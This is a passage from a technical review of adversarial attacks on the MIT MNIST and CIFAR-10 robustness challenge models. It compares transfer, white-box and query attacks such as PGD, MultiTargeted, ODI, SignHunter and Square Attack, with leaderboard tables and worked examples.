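PGD searches for a new perturbation for every image. AdvGAN trains a neural network, the generator, to produce perturbations directly. It borrows its design from generative adversarial networks, a method for creating realistic images in which two networks compete. (The word "adversarial" refers to this competition.) Given an image x, the generator G outputs a perturbation G(x), and the altered image is x + G(x). A second network, the discriminator, tries to tell altered images from real ones. The generator's training minimizes

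L = L_adv + α · L_GAN + β · L_hinge.

L_adv is small when the attacked classifier gives the answer that the attacker wants. Xiao and colleagues use a version of the CW loss for this term. L_GAN is small when the discriminator classifies altered images as real. L_hinge is the average of max(0, ‖G(x)‖₂ − c), where ‖G(x)‖₂ is the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes and c is a chosen bound. Changes whose overall size is no larger than c add nothing to this term. The constants α and β weight the last two terms. All MNIST examples also had to stay within the limit of 0.3 per pixel.

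The discriminator improved the attack's success rate as well as the look of the images. In a test on MNIST, the full method fooled the classifier 98.3% of the time. The rate was 91.1% without the discriminator and 86.2% with a simpler penalty on the perturbation's size. Xiao and colleagues suggest that AdvGAN succeeds because its images stay closer to real data. Excluding training time, the generator also produces 1,000 adversarial examples in less than 0.01 seconds, compared with 0.06 seconds for FGSM.

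Training the generator requires gradients from the attacked classifier. For a black-box target, Xiao and colleagues first train a local network to imitate the target's outputs, a procedure called distillation. If the local network is trained only on ordinary images, its outputs for altered images may be quite different from the target's. They therefore alternate between training the generator against the local network and retraining the local network on the target's outputs for the generated images. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, this alternating training raised the attack's success rate from 10.3% to 78.5%.

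The contest did not offer such queries, and the paper does not identify the winning entry's local network. The entrants could have trained a generator on the public model or on copies of it. With access to the public model's weights, AdvGAN reduced that model's accuracy to 88.93%, compared with 93.66% for PGD in the same tests. This gap overstates AdvGAN's advantage, because PGD with 50 random restarts reduced the closely related secret model's accuracy to 89.62%.

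AdvGAN's contest score was close to what a single direct attack achieved. One run of 100-step PGD with the secret weights left the model with 92.52% accuracy using the cross-entropy loss and 93.04% using the CW loss, so AdvGAN slightly outperformed one of these attacks without having the weights. By the criteria of Athalye and colleagues, that is a warning sign about the direct attack. With 50 restarts, PGD on the CW loss lowered accuracy to 89.71%, clearly beating AdvGAN. A single run was therefore too weak a test of the MNIST model.

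### The CIFAR-10 leaderboard

No outsider improved on the organizers' own attacks on CIFAR-10. The black-box leaderboard consists of four seeded entries, all dated 12 July 2017.

| Attack | Source network | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD with cross-entropy | public model | 63.39% |
| PGD with CW loss | public model | 64.38% |
| FGSM with CW loss | public model | 67.25% |
| FGSM with CW loss | standard model | 85.23% |

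Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly reproduced the top of the leaderboard as it stood on 22 February 2019. Their excerpt lists their own query attack above the two seeded PGD entries and includes no outside transfer attacks.

On CIFAR-10, the source networks ranked in the opposite order from MNIST. The standard model was nearly useless as a source, and PGD on the public model was the best attack. An entrant could therefore get a strong result by running the released code, which left less room for improvement. AdvGAN might not have helped much on CIFAR-10. Xiao and colleagues ran black-box tests against networks trained on PGD examples. AdvGAN succeeded on 12.2% of MNIST images and FGSM on 2.4%, but on CIFAR-10 the rates were 24.28% and 22.96%.

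Few people entered the contest, so an unbeaten score is weak evidence of robustness. When the group described the contest in a later version of its paper, it had received about fifteen MNIST submissions, and no CIFAR-10 submission had beaten the group's own attack.

### Why transfer was limited

A perturbation made for one network carries over to another if it also raises the second network's loss. An attack on the linear classifier with weights 1, −2, 2 and −1 shows that this may not happen. The attack changes the pixels 0.6, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6, which changes the classifier's output from "7" to "3". A second classifier has weights 2, −1, −1 and 2, a vector at right angles to the first classifier's weights. It also classifies the original image as a "7", with a score of 1.3. Its score on the altered image is still 1.3, because the effects of the pixel changes cancel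 out.

Mądry and colleagues looked for the same effect in real networks. They trained pairs of MNIST networks with the same method but different starting weights, and measured the angle between the two networks' gradients at the same image. For comparison, they measured the angles between one network's gradients at random pairs of images, which clustered around 90 degrees. The gradients of two standard networks were somewhat aligned, while those of two networks trained on FGSM examples were much less so.

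They also made adversarial examples on one network of each pair and tried them on both. The larger networks have twice as many filters.

| Training | Size | FGSM, source | FGSM, copy | PGD, source | PGD, copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | normal | 3.9% | 41.9% | 0.0% | 26.0% |
| Standard | larger | 7.2% | 44.6% | 0.0% | 35.0% |
| On FGSM examples | normal | 99.9% | 62.0% | 0.0% | 54.1% |
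| On FGSM examples | larger | 99.4% | 71.6% | 0.0% | 60.6% |

Accuracy on transferred examples rose as the gradients became less alike. In plots for individual images, the copy's loss also started to rise later along the path to the adversarial example, and rose less steeply. But this accuracy can be misleading, because networks can become less similar without becoming more robust. In the last two columns, training on FGSM examples more than doubled the normal-sized copy's accuracy on transferred PGD examples, from 26.0% to 54.1%, but PGD applied directly still succeeded on every image.

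The group reported these angles only for standard and FGSM-trained networks, so applying the explanation to the challenge models is an extrapolation. For CIFAR-10, the group did include PGD-trained networks. The table gives results for the wide architecture under 7-step PGD. Each row is a target, and the three middle columns show its accuracy on examples made with a separately trained source network.

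| Target | No attack | Standard source | FGSM-trained source | PGD-trained source | Direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 0.0% | 51.3% | 79.7% | 4.1% |
| FGSM-trained | 90.3% | 56.5% | 0.0% | 71.6% | 0.0% |
| PGD-trained | 87.3% | 86.0% | 86.3% | 64.2% | 50.0% |

Between two standard networks, the transfer attack did even more damage than the direct attack, which is odd and suggests that differences of a few points may not be meaningful. Against the PGD-trained target, examples from a standard network lowered accuracy by only 1.3 points, while examples from another PGD-trained network lowered it by 23.1. To do much damage, the attacker needed a source network trained in the same way as the target, which fits the seeded results. Even then, the transfer attack did only about 60% as much damage as a direct attack.

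Mądry and colleagues concluded that training against stronger attacks and using larger networks both make transfer harder. The evidence on size is less convincing for PGD-trained networks on CIFAR-10. Accuracy after a transfer attack was 57.7% between two networks of the original width and 64.2% between two wide ones. But the wide networks also had higher accuracy before the attack, 87.3% compared with 79.4%. Both kinds kept about 73% of their original accuracy, so the extra width made little difference to how well attacks transferred.

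### What a hidden target can test

The contest showed that the secret models' robust accuracy was at most 92.76% on MNIST and 63.39% on CIFAR-10, but these upper bounds were loose. One run of 20-step PGD using the CIFAR-10 model's weights reduced its accuracy to 47.04%, and Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly later reduced it to 47.16% using only queries. The contest's bound for CIFAR-10 was therefore at least 16 percentage points above the model's true robust accuracy.

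A transfer test can still expose gradient masking. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked an ImageNet network trained on one-step adversarial examples, a direct one-step attack caused errors on 26.6% of images, while the same attack transferred from an undefended network caused errors on 36.3%. They advise testing every defense with both direct and transferred attacks. On the CIFAR-10 challenge model, by contrast, direct attacks did far more damage than transferred ones.

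A defense can do well in a transfer contest and still be easy to break for an attacker who has its weights. A 2017 competition at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, scored defenses by their average accuracy against attacks that could not query them. Tramèr and colleagues entered a network trained partly on adversarial examples from other networks, and it placed first of 70 in the opening round with 95.3% average accuracy. In their own tests of similarly trained networks, transferred attacks caused error rates of at most 34%, but a one-step attack that used the weights and started with a small random change to the image caused roughly 65%. The winner of the final round also averaged 95.3%, but its accuracy fell to 11.8% on some attacks. The MIT leaderboards ranked attacks individually, so an average could not hide such failures.

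Tramèr and colleagues defend black-box robustness as a reasonable and more achievable goal for systems in use, since an attacker may be unable to query, for example, a classifier inside a self-driving car. Their argument holds only if the weights stay secret and attackers have no better source network than the contest entrants had.

The organizers of a later contest decided that transfer alone was too weak a test. *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) proposed a competition between robust models and attacks, and the rules on AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Robust Model Track)* page allowed attackers up to 1,000 queries per image. A chapter on the completed contest, also called *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, justifies the queries by analogy with cryptography, arguing that the real test of a model is how it withstands attacks designed specifically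 against it. The MIT group made such attacks on its own models possible in late 2017 by publishing the secret weights.

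## Attacks with full access to the released models

With the weights of the secret models, attackers could compute the gradients they had lacked and check their own results. An entrant could run an attack many times, see which runs fooled the model, and submit the successful version of each image. This gave entrants the full benefit of random restarts, though the file format stayed the same.

The organizers started the new white-box leaderboards with standard attacks, the strongest of which lowered accuracy more than any transfer attack had. Later improvements were so small that they can be counted in individual images, each of which accounts for 0.01 percentage points of accuracy.

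### White-box results on MNIST

Mądry and colleagues accepted white-box entries to the MNIST challenge for four and a half years, until 3 May 2022. Their final leaderboard has six seeded entries and twelve from outsiders.

| Attack | Entrant | Date | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Local Attack | Siyuan Yi | 30 August 2021 | 88.00% |
| PCROS Attack | Chen Wan | 28 October 2020 | 88.04% |
| Adaptive Distributionally Adversarial Attack | Tianhang Zheng | 29 February 2019 (probably 2020) | 88.06% |
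| PGD with Output Diversified Initialization | Yusuke Tashiro | 15 February 2020 | 88.13% |
| Square Attack | Francesco Croce | 14 January 2020 | 88.25% |
| First-order attack with quantized gradients | Zhuanghua Liu | 16 October 2019 | 88.32% |
| MultiTargeted | Sven Gowal | 28 August 2019 | 88.36% |
| Interval Attacks | Shiqi Wang | 28 February 2019 | 88.42% |
| Distributionally Adversarial Attack, several settings merged | Tianhang Zheng | 13 January 2019 | 88.56% |
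| Interval Attacks | Shiqi Wang | 6 January 2019 | 88.59% |
| Distributionally Adversarial Attack | Tianhang Zheng | 13 August 2018 | 88.79% |
| First-order attack on the score difference for the best target class | Samarth Gupta | 23 May 2018 | 88.85% |
| 100-step PGD, cross-entropy, 50 restarts | seeded | 6 November 2017 | 89.62% |
| 100-step PGD, CW loss, 50 restarts | seeded | 6 November 2017 | 89.71% |
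| 100-step PGD, cross-entropy | seeded | 6 November 2017 | 92.52% |
| 100-step PGD, CW loss | seeded | 6 November 2017 | 93.04% |
| FGSM, cross-entropy | seeded | 6 November 2017 | 96.36% |
| FGSM, CW loss | seeded | 6 November 2017 | 96.40% |

The leaderboard date of 29 February 2019 must be a mistake, because 2019 was not a leap year, and the entry probably dates from 2020. In October 2019, Gowal, Uesato and colleagues ranked their MultiTargeted attack first, with 88.36%, in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*. That ranking would have been wrong if the 88.06% entry had already been on the leaderboard. With the year corrected to 2020, every outside entry set a new record when it arrived.

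Gupta's attack made the largest single advance, 0.77 points, which was almost half of the total that outsiders gained. The other eleven entries together gained 0.85 points, or 85 images, over more than three years.

### What restarts contributed

A single run of 100-step PGD made the model misclassify 748 digits. Using 50 restarts raised that number to 1,038, an increase of 290 images, or 2.90 percentage points. All the new attacks submitted over the following three years and ten months added 162 images, or 1.62 points, for a total of 1,200.

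A little probability explains why restarts help so much at first and so little later. Suppose that one run breaks a certain image with probability p. If the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of n runs succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a single run has probability p = 0.02 of breaking an image, 50 runs break it 64% of the time. With p = 0.001, 50 runs succeed only 5% of the time, and it takes 1,800 runs to reach 83%. Fifty restarts therefore break many of the moderately difficult images, but not those that need far more runs or a better search method.

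Adding steps to each run had much less effect on MNIST. In *Distributionally Adversarial Attack*, Zheng, Chen and Ren (2018) doubled the number of PGD steps to 200, kept the 50 restarts, and measured 89.49% accuracy, which is 13 fewer correctly classified images than for the seeded entry. They also ran a one-step attack from 50 random starts. It reduced the model's accuracy to 93.48%, compared with 96.36% for the seeded FGSM entry, and came within a percentage point of a full PGD run.

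### White-box results on CIFAR-10

By August 2018, the CIFAR-10 leaderboard of Mądry and colleagues had four seeded entries and two from Zheng. Later results come from attack papers, including *Diversity Can Be Transferred* (Tashiro, Song and Ermon, 2020). The two most recent results are listed under the dates of their papers.

| Attack | Tested by | Date | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with Output Diversified Initialization | Tashiro's group | March 2020 | 44.00% |
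| MultiTargeted | Gowal's group | October 2019 | 44.03% |
| Distributionally Adversarial Attack | Tianhang Zheng | 21 August 2018 | 44.71% |
| 20-step PGD, cross-entropy, 10 restarts | Tianhang Zheng | 24 August 2018 | 45.21% |
| 20-step PGD, cross-entropy | seeded | 10 December 2017 | 47.04% |
| 20-step PGD, CW loss | seeded | 10 December 2017 | 47.76% |
| FGSM, CW loss | seeded | 10 December 2017 | 54.92% |
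| FGSM, cross-entropy | seeded | 10 December 2017 | 55.55% |

Ten restarts lowered the accuracy by 1.83 points, and the best later attack lowered it by another 1.21. The pattern is similar to the one on MNIST, but the organizers' initial CIFAR-10 entries did not include an attack with restarts, so the ten-restart result comes from Zheng.

Running PGD for more steps lowered this model's accuracy at least as much as restarting it. Zheng and colleagues ran PGD once for 100 steps, without a random start, and measured 45.09% accuracy. Ten restarts of 20 steps need twice as many gradient computations and left accuracy slightly higher. The seeded 20-step attack had therefore stopped too early, and a defender who relied on it would have overstated the model's robustness by about two points, even against attacks that already existed.

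### Attacking many images together

PGD alters each image separately. Zheng and colleagues proposed altering a whole batch of images jointly, treating the batch as a sample from a distribution and searching for the distribution that does the most damage. Their objective combines the average loss with a second term that grows as the altered images move away from a distribution that favors images with low loss.

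In practice the method replaces the gradient in each PGD step. In the more successful of the two versions, image i moves according to the sign of

∇L(xᵢ) + (c/M) · Σⱼ [ K(xᵢ, xⱼ) ∇L(xⱼ) + ∇ⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ) ].

M is the number of images in the batch, c is a constant, and the sum runs over the batch. K measures how similar two images are, from close to 0 for very different images to 1 for identical ones. The first term in the brackets adds the gradients of similar images to image i's own. The second term, the gradient of K with respect to xⱼ, pushes image i away from its neighbors. If c is zero, the method is ordinary PGD.

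The images usually influence one another only weakly. Zheng and colleagues scaled K so that two images at the median distance have a similarity of 1/M, which is 0.005 for the batch of 200 that produced their MNIST record. But PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so even a small addition can reverse the direction in which it changes a pixel if the image's own gradient at that pixel is smaller. The method can therefore affect how PGD perturbs images that the model classifies confidently, where the cross-entropy loss is almost flat.

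A single run of the new attack reduced the MNIST model's accuracy to about 90.5%, compared with about 92.5% for a single run of PGD. With 50 restarts of 200 steps each, the new attack reduced it to 88.79% and PGD to 89.49%. The gap shrank from two points to 0.70 because, with enough attempts, PGD also broke many of the images that the new attack broke in one run. A simpler change, averaging the current gradient with earlier ones, gave 89.29%.

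On CIFAR-10, the new attack had almost no lead over PGD. One 100-step run reduced accuracy to 44.98%, which was 0.11 points (11 images) lower than with PGD at the same number of steps. With the CW loss, the new attack was three images worse than PGD. Zheng and colleagues suspect that photographs are too varied for a batch of test images to represent their distribution well. On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, their attack led 20-step PGD by half a point, with ten restarts each. Part of this larger gap may come from other settings, such as the number of steps.

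The paper describes the attack as the first and only one of its kind to outperform PGD. That claim is hard to accept, because the leaderboard shows that Gupta's attack had reduced accuracy to 88.85% three months earlier, in May 2018, fooling only six fewer images.

### Choosing the wrong class in advance

Gupta's entry raised the score of one wrong class relative to that of the correct class, using the best choice of wrong class for each image. Gowal and colleagues developed the same idea more fully in MultiTargeted and explained why it can help.

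The CW loss follows whichever wrong class currently has the highest score, and that class may be a dead end. Take a single pixel that can change by δ, anywhere from −1 to 1, and two wrong classes, A and B. Suppose their scores relative to the correct class are

A: −1 + 0.8δ and B: −1 − 1.5δ.

Class A never overtakes the correct class, and is 0.2 behind even at δ = 1. Class B leads the correct class by 0.5 at δ = −1. The CW loss is the larger of the two classes' margins over the correct class, so it rises in both directions from δ = 0. If PGD starts to the right of zero, it moves to δ = 1, where the model's answer is still correct. It reaches the misclassification only if it starts to the left, so two random starts succeed with probability 75%.

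MultiTargeted gives each restart one fixed target class t and maximizes

(score of class t) − (score of the correct class).

The attack targets each wrong class in turn. In the example, the run targeting B rises steadily to δ = −1 from any starting point, so two runs are always enough. On a ten-class dataset, the attacker needs at least nine restarts, one for each wrong class, and divides any extra restarts among the nine targets.

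Gowal and colleagues proved that this procedure always finds the worst perturbation for a linear classifier, provided that it targets every wrong class and that the allowed region is convex, meaning it has no dents or holes. The difference between two linear scores is linear, so it has no local peaks lower than its highest point, whereas the maximum of several such differences can have them, as the example shows.

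They also generated a million random linear classifiers with three classes and one input. With two restarts, ordinary PGD found an error for 96.16% of the inputs where one existed, but only 92.39% when just one of the two wrong classes was reachable. An attacker can usually reach few wrong classes on a robust model, so untargeted attacks are most likely to waste restarts on robust models.

Deep networks do not satisfy the theorem's assumptions, and Gowal and colleagues constructed cases where ordinary PGD does better. They expected MultiTargeted to work well where a network is almost linear within the box. On the challenge models, MultiTargeted beat tuned ordinary PGD by 0.48 points on CIFAR-10 but lost to it by 0.15 points on MNIST.

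### How far ordinary PGD could go

The tuned PGD attack reached 88.21% on MNIST, which would have topped the leaderboard in 2019. Gowal and colleagues had found that the usual settings (a constant step size, the sign of the gradient and the cross-entropy loss) were never the best for any dataset or model they had tested during the previous year.

They usually began tuning with three changes. They used the CW loss, and they cut the step size tenfold halfway through the run and again three quarters of the way through, so that the attack made large moves early and fine adjustments later. They also replaced the sign function with Adam, an optimizer that scales each pixel's step according to the recent size of its gradient. Adam gave more consistent results and depended less on the choice of step size, although the sign function sometimes worked better, for example on networks whose units saturate.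 They advised attackers to use any remaining computing time for restarts once a single run worked well.

Tashiro and colleagues report that the tuned MNIST attack used up to 1,800 restarts of 1,000 steps each, or 1.8 million gradient computations per image, compared with 5,000 for the seeded attack with 50 restarts. The attack reaches this limit on every image it fails to break. There were 8,821 such images, which together required roughly 16 billion gradient computations.

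Outsiders lowered the accuracy on the MNIST leaderboard by 1.62 points after the organizers' best entry. Ordinary PGD, with better settings and 360 times the computation, could account for 1.41 of those points, which leaves a gap of 21 images between tuned PGD and the final record. New ideas may have reduced the computation needed to find the other errors, but PGD, which the group had used to train the model, could have found most of them.

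This also reasonably supports the conjecture by Mądry and colleagues that no gradient-based attack would do much better than PGD, but only if PGD is run with well-chosen settings and a great many restarts. On the secret MNIST model, a single run of 100-step PGD missed at least 452 images that a later attack broke, and PGD with 50 restarts still missed at least 162.

### Better starting points

An attacker could replace the 1,800 random starts with a few chosen to produce different scores. Tashiro and colleagues observed that random points in the box differ in their pixels but often produce almost the same scores. PGD runs from such points begin with the same highest-scoring wrong class and may fail in the same way.

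Their method, Output Diversified Initialization (ODI), spreads the starting points across the model's outputs. Before each restart it draws one random weight between −1 and 1 for every class. If f(x) is the list of scores and w the list of weights, the attacker takes a few steps of the form

x ← Π( x + η · sign(∇ₓ(w · f(x))) ),

where η is the step size and Π again returns the image to the box. Suppose the weights are 0.9 for "3", −0.8 for "7" and close to zero for the other digits. The steps then raise the score of "3" and lower that of "7", whatever the correct answer is. The next restart draws new weights and sets off in a different direction. Two such steps were enough in most of the tests, and ordinary PGD took over from there.

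On a robust CIFAR-10 model, the average distance between the scores at two starting points was 6.41 with ODI and 0.38 with uniformly random starts. Replacing the ODI steps with two PGD steps gave only 0.43, so the diversity came from ODI's random weights and not just from taking steps before the attack.

Tashiro and colleagues then compared the two kinds of start on the secret challenge models with equal computation. Both attacks used 20 restarts, and the ODI version took two fewer PGD steps to offset its two initialization steps. ODI lowered accuracy from 46.06% to 44.45% on CIFAR-10 and from 90.31% to 90.21% on MNIST. The MNIST difference was ten images, and repeated trials of the ODI attack varied by about five images.

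The CIFAR-10 comparison somewhat overstates ODI's gain. Zheng had already reached 45.21% with 20-step PGD and only ten restarts, so the baseline of 46.06% after twenty restarts was weak, perhaps because it used a different loss or step size. Measured against Zheng's result, the gain is 0.76 points instead of 1.61, which is still considerable for so small a change.

*Dynamically Sampled Nonlocal Gradients for Stronger Adversarial Attacks* (2020) found the same difference between the datasets in a separate test. ODI raised PGD's success rate by 1.8% on CIFAR-10 but made little difference on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format as MNIST. Tashiro and colleagues suggest that the larger CIFAR-10 network is less linear, so that random changes to the pixels are a less reliable guide to how the scores will change.

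The counts of steps and restarts also let readers compare how much computation the strongest attacks use. The first row gives the standard attacks from the leaderboards.

| Attack | MNIST steps × restarts | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 steps × restarts | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PGD | 100 × 50 | 89.62% | 20 × 10 | 45.21% |
| Tuned PGD | 1,000 × 1,800 | 88.21% | 1,000 × 180 | 44.51% |
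| MultiTargeted | 1,000 × 1,800 | 88.36% | 1,000 × 180 | 44.03% |
| Tuned PGD with ODI | 1,000 × 1,000 | 88.13% | 150 × 20 | 44.00% |

On CIFAR-10, ODI's result was within three images of MultiTargeted's, with one sixtieth of the computation. Even untuned ODI, with 20 steps and 20 restarts, did slightly better than tuned PGD with 450 times as many gradient computations. On MNIST, ODI needed a million gradient computations per image to fool the model on eight more images than tuned PGD.

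Attackers of the CIFAR-10 model could save most of their effort by choosing better targets or starting points, and the accuracy then stayed near 44%. No gradient method saved as much effort on the MNIST model, where attackers kept finding a few more errors as they put in more effort.

### Looking beyond the slope at one point

Shiqi Wang's Interval Attacks use information about a wider region than an ordinary gradient, which describes the loss only in the immediate neighborhood of the current image. The attacker computes lower and upper bounds on the network's scores for all images in a small region and uses the slopes of these bounds to choose a direction. The attacker moves in that direction and then searches the surrounding area with PGD.

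Interval arithmetic can supply such bounds. Suppose one pixel lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and has weight 1, and another lies between 0.3 and 0.5 and has weight −2. Their weighted sum is at least 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.6 and at most 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. Repeating the calculation layer by layer gives bounds for the whole network, although they become looser with each layer. An attacker can still use loose bounds to move toward a region that the local slope would have led away from.

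Wang's first entry, in January 2019, lowered the MNIST record by 20 images, the largest advance after Gupta's. A week later Zheng took the lead by three images with a file that merged the results of several settings of his own attack. Wang retook first place in February, lowering the record by another 14 images. Merging works like restarting, except that the runs differ in their settings rather than their starting points. Because an entrant who combines more runs can win with a weaker attack, small leads are a poor guide to which method is better.

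Zhuanghua Liu's entry changed how the attacker rounds the gradient. Standard PGD already rounds as coarsely as possible, because it uses only the gradient's sign and so moves a pixel with a slope of 0.9 as far as one with a slope of 0.001. The phrase "quantized gradients" in the entry's title suggests that it used different rounding levels. The attack fooled the model on four more images than MultiTargeted did.

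### Measuring the distance to the boundary

All of these attacks search for the highest loss within a fixed limit. The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2019, instead searches for the smallest change that causes an error. The attacker then checks whether that change is within the limit.

A linear classifier has a flat boundary between two classes, so the distance from an image to the boundary is easy to calculate. For the four-pixel classifier this distance is 0.05, and an attack with a larger limit always succeeds. A deep network has a curved boundary. FAB approximates it with a flat one at the current point, moves toward the nearest point on the flat boundary, and repeats the calculation there. After finding a misclassified image, it moves back toward the original and looks for a closer one.

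This approach has a practical advantage for measuring robustness. A PGD run at a limit of 8 shows only whether the attack found an error within that limit, while FAB returns a distance. If FAB returns 6.5, the image is vulnerable at limits of 7 and 8. It may also be vulnerable at 6, because FAB can miss closer adversarial examples.

According to Gowal and colleagues, FAB overtook the Distributionally Adversarial Attack on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, and MultiTargeted then took first place. FAB's score must therefore have been between those two attacks' scores of 44.71% and 44.03%. FAB later became part of AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks. According to the suite's documentation, as reproduced by the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms, FAB minimizes the size of the perturbation.

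### Whether enough people tried

Nine people submitted the twelve outside entries on the MNIST white-box leaderboard. The organizers didn't pay them, and they competed only for a place on the leaderboard and a link to their code. The small number of unpaid entrants is a reason to distrust the measured accuracy, because attacks that nobody tried could not lower it. A later contest shows that many more people might have taken part. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022), written by the contest's winners, reports that 1,681 teams entered a white-box attack competition at CVPR 2021, a computer vision conference.

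The number of entrants understates the effort that went into attacking these two models, because most of the work was done for research papers. Some of the nine named entrants belonged to larger groups. Gowal submitted MultiTargeted for a six-person team at DeepMind, a large AI laboratory, and the team's attack on MNIST used more computation than a casual entrant would have had access to. Tashiro worked with two colleagues at Stanford, and Zheng with two at universities in Buffalo and Zhejiang.

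These groups also had a professional reason to succeed, even without a prize. Zheng et al. and Gowal et al. both reported their first places on the two MIT leaderboards in their abstracts. Researchers who propose a new attack need a target that existing attacks have not already defeated, such as the challenge models. A model with 0% accuracy under PGD would have been useless, since no later attack could have lowered its accuracy further.

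The fixed weights and limits also made results easy to compare. Researchers otherwise had trouble testing attacks against one another. When Dong and colleagues prepared a benchmark of 15 attacks, they found that each public software toolkit contained fewer than ten of them. On the challenge models, a group could compare its score with a published one without reimplementing the other attack.

Competition for first place is a limited way of finding errors, because an entrant needs to beat the previous record by only one image and has no reason to continue after that. The leaderboard also scores each entry separately. Two attacks that each break 1,200 images may break somewhat different ones, so fewer than 8,800 images may have survived all the entries.

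A more serious weakness is that the attackers mostly searched in similar ways. MultiTargeted, ODI and the Distributionally Adversarial Attack are all versions of PGD, and Interval Attacks finish by running it. If following the MNIST model's gradients made them all miss the same adversarial examples, more PGD variants would not have helped. An independent check required an attack that did not use gradients, and Croce submitted one, the Square Attack, in January 2020. Its score of 88.25% differed from that of tuned PGD by only four images.

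## Attacks without gradients, and a look inside the MNIST model

Anyone who has a network's weights can also run a query attack on it, so no query attack should beat the best white-box attack. If a query attack breaks more images than PGD, then PGD has missed adversarial examples, either because the tester ran it with too few steps or restarts or because gradient masking made the gradients misleading. To find out which, the tester has to compare the query attack with a well-run gradient attack.

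Defenders often make this check with a transfer attack. *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021), for example, reports that a defense had 70.13% accuracy against PGD examples from another network and 44.83% against direct PGD, and counts this as evidence against masking. This check is lenient, since a transfer attack may fail only because the two networks differ. Query attacks avoid that problem. After the MIT group released the secret weights, researchers tried two query attacks, SignHunter and Square Attack, on the challenge models.

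### SignHunter

FGSM and PGD use only the sign of the gradient at each pixel. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly reasoned that a black-box attacker therefore does not need to estimate the gradient's size, or even to get every sign right. On undefended networks, an attacker who knew the signs of the largest 30% of the gradient's entries and guessed the rest still caused errors on about 70% of images.

SignHunter searches for the signs by divide and conquer:

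1. Give every pixel a sign, plus or minus, change each pixel by ε in that direction, and query the loss.
2. Flip all the signs and query again. Keep the flip if the loss is at least as high as before, and otherwise undo it.
3. Do the same for the first half of the pixels, the second half, each quarter, each eighth, and so on down to single pixels.
4. If any queries remain, start again from the altered image.

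The four-pixel classifier with weights 1, −2, 2 and −1 illustrates the search. The image 0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 has a score of 0.3 and the label "7", and the attacker tries to lower the score because that raises the loss. If ε is 0.1 and the starting signs are +, +, −, −, the first query gives a score of 0.1. Flipping all four signs raises the score to 0.5, so the attacker undoes the flip. Flipping only the first two signs or only the last two gives 0.3, so the attacker undoes each of those flips too. Flipping only the first sign lowers the score to −0.1, which changes the classifier's answer to "3" on the fifth query.

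Flipping a large group helps when most of its signs are wrong, because one query then corrects many pixels. Pixels where the loss is steeper count for more. A full pass takes up to 2,047 queries for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image and up to 8,191 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly proved that after a full pass the attack is at least as effective as FGSM, provided the change in loss across a step approximates the slope well.

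SignHunter was allowed 5,000 queries per image on the secret models, to match the 50 restarts of 100 steps in the organizers' PGD attack. This was enough for two full passes on MNIST but not one on CIFAR-10. SignHunter reduced accuracy to 91.47% on MNIST, with an average of 233 queries per successful attack, and to 47.16% on CIFAR-10, with an average of 569. In a separate test on the standard MNIST model, it succeeded on all 1,000 images, with an average of 12 queries.

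On MNIST, PGD with 50 restarts left accuracy at 89.62% and broke 185 more images than SignHunter, using as many gradient computations as SignHunter had queries. A single PGD run left accuracy at 92.52% and broke 105 fewer images than SignHunter, so a tester who ran PGD only once would have suspected gradient masking. On CIFAR-10, SignHunter broke 12 fewer images than a single 20-step PGD run, which left accuracy at 47.04%, and 195 fewer than PGD with ten restarts, which left it at 45.21%. Neither comparison with restarted PGD points to masking.

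SignHunter is not fully independent of gradients, however. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (Suya, Chi and colleagues, 2019) classes it with the black-box attacks that estimate gradients rather than those that search without them. Attacks that estimate a gradient from small changes in the input can fail for the same reason as PGD, because small changes barely affect the loss where it is flat. SignHunter partly avoids this because it changes each pixel by the full ε, so every query in the first pass tests a real candidate at a corner of the box. Later passes start from an altered image, and their candidates may lie away from the corners. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly saw the loss dip at the start of each new pass on MNIST and suspected that this was the cause. Their 91.47% may therefore understate what the same number of queries can achieve.

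### Square Attack

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses no gradients. It relies on random search, an optimization method from the 1960s that makes a random change and keeps it only if it helps.

The attacker first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each raised or lowered by ε at random. At each later step, the attacker picks a square at a random position and moves all its pixels to ε above or ε below their original values, choosing one direction for each colour channel. The attacker keeps the change if the CW loss rises. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, from 25 pixels a side to 2 with the MNIST settings.

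The square shape suits convolutional networks, whose filters process small square windows. A change affects a filter most when it covers the filter's whole window. A 6 by 6 pixel square contains 16 complete 3 by 3 windows. A 4 by 9 rectangle has the same area but contains 14, and a 2 by 18 strip contains none. In a test on an undefended ImageNet network, square changes needed 73 queries on average, while changes to the same number of scattered pixels needed 339.

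Square Attack, with 50 restarts of 20,000 queries each, lowered the model's accuracy to 88.25%, a result Croce submitted to the MNIST leaderboard in January 2020. If the misdated 88.06% entry is from 2020, Square Attack caused seven more misclassifications than the best of the earlier entries, all of which were gradient attacks. Gowal and colleagues' tuned PGD, which was not on the leaderboard, had already done slightly better.

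The leaderboard result took up to a million queries per image, which makes it hard to compare with attacks that use fewer. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-Free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran Square Attack once on each challenge model, with 5,000 queries per image. Accuracy under this attack was 88.56% on MNIST and 53.10% on CIFAR-10. They also ran Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size. The table lists these results with earlier ones and gives the maximum number of gradient computations or queries per image for each.

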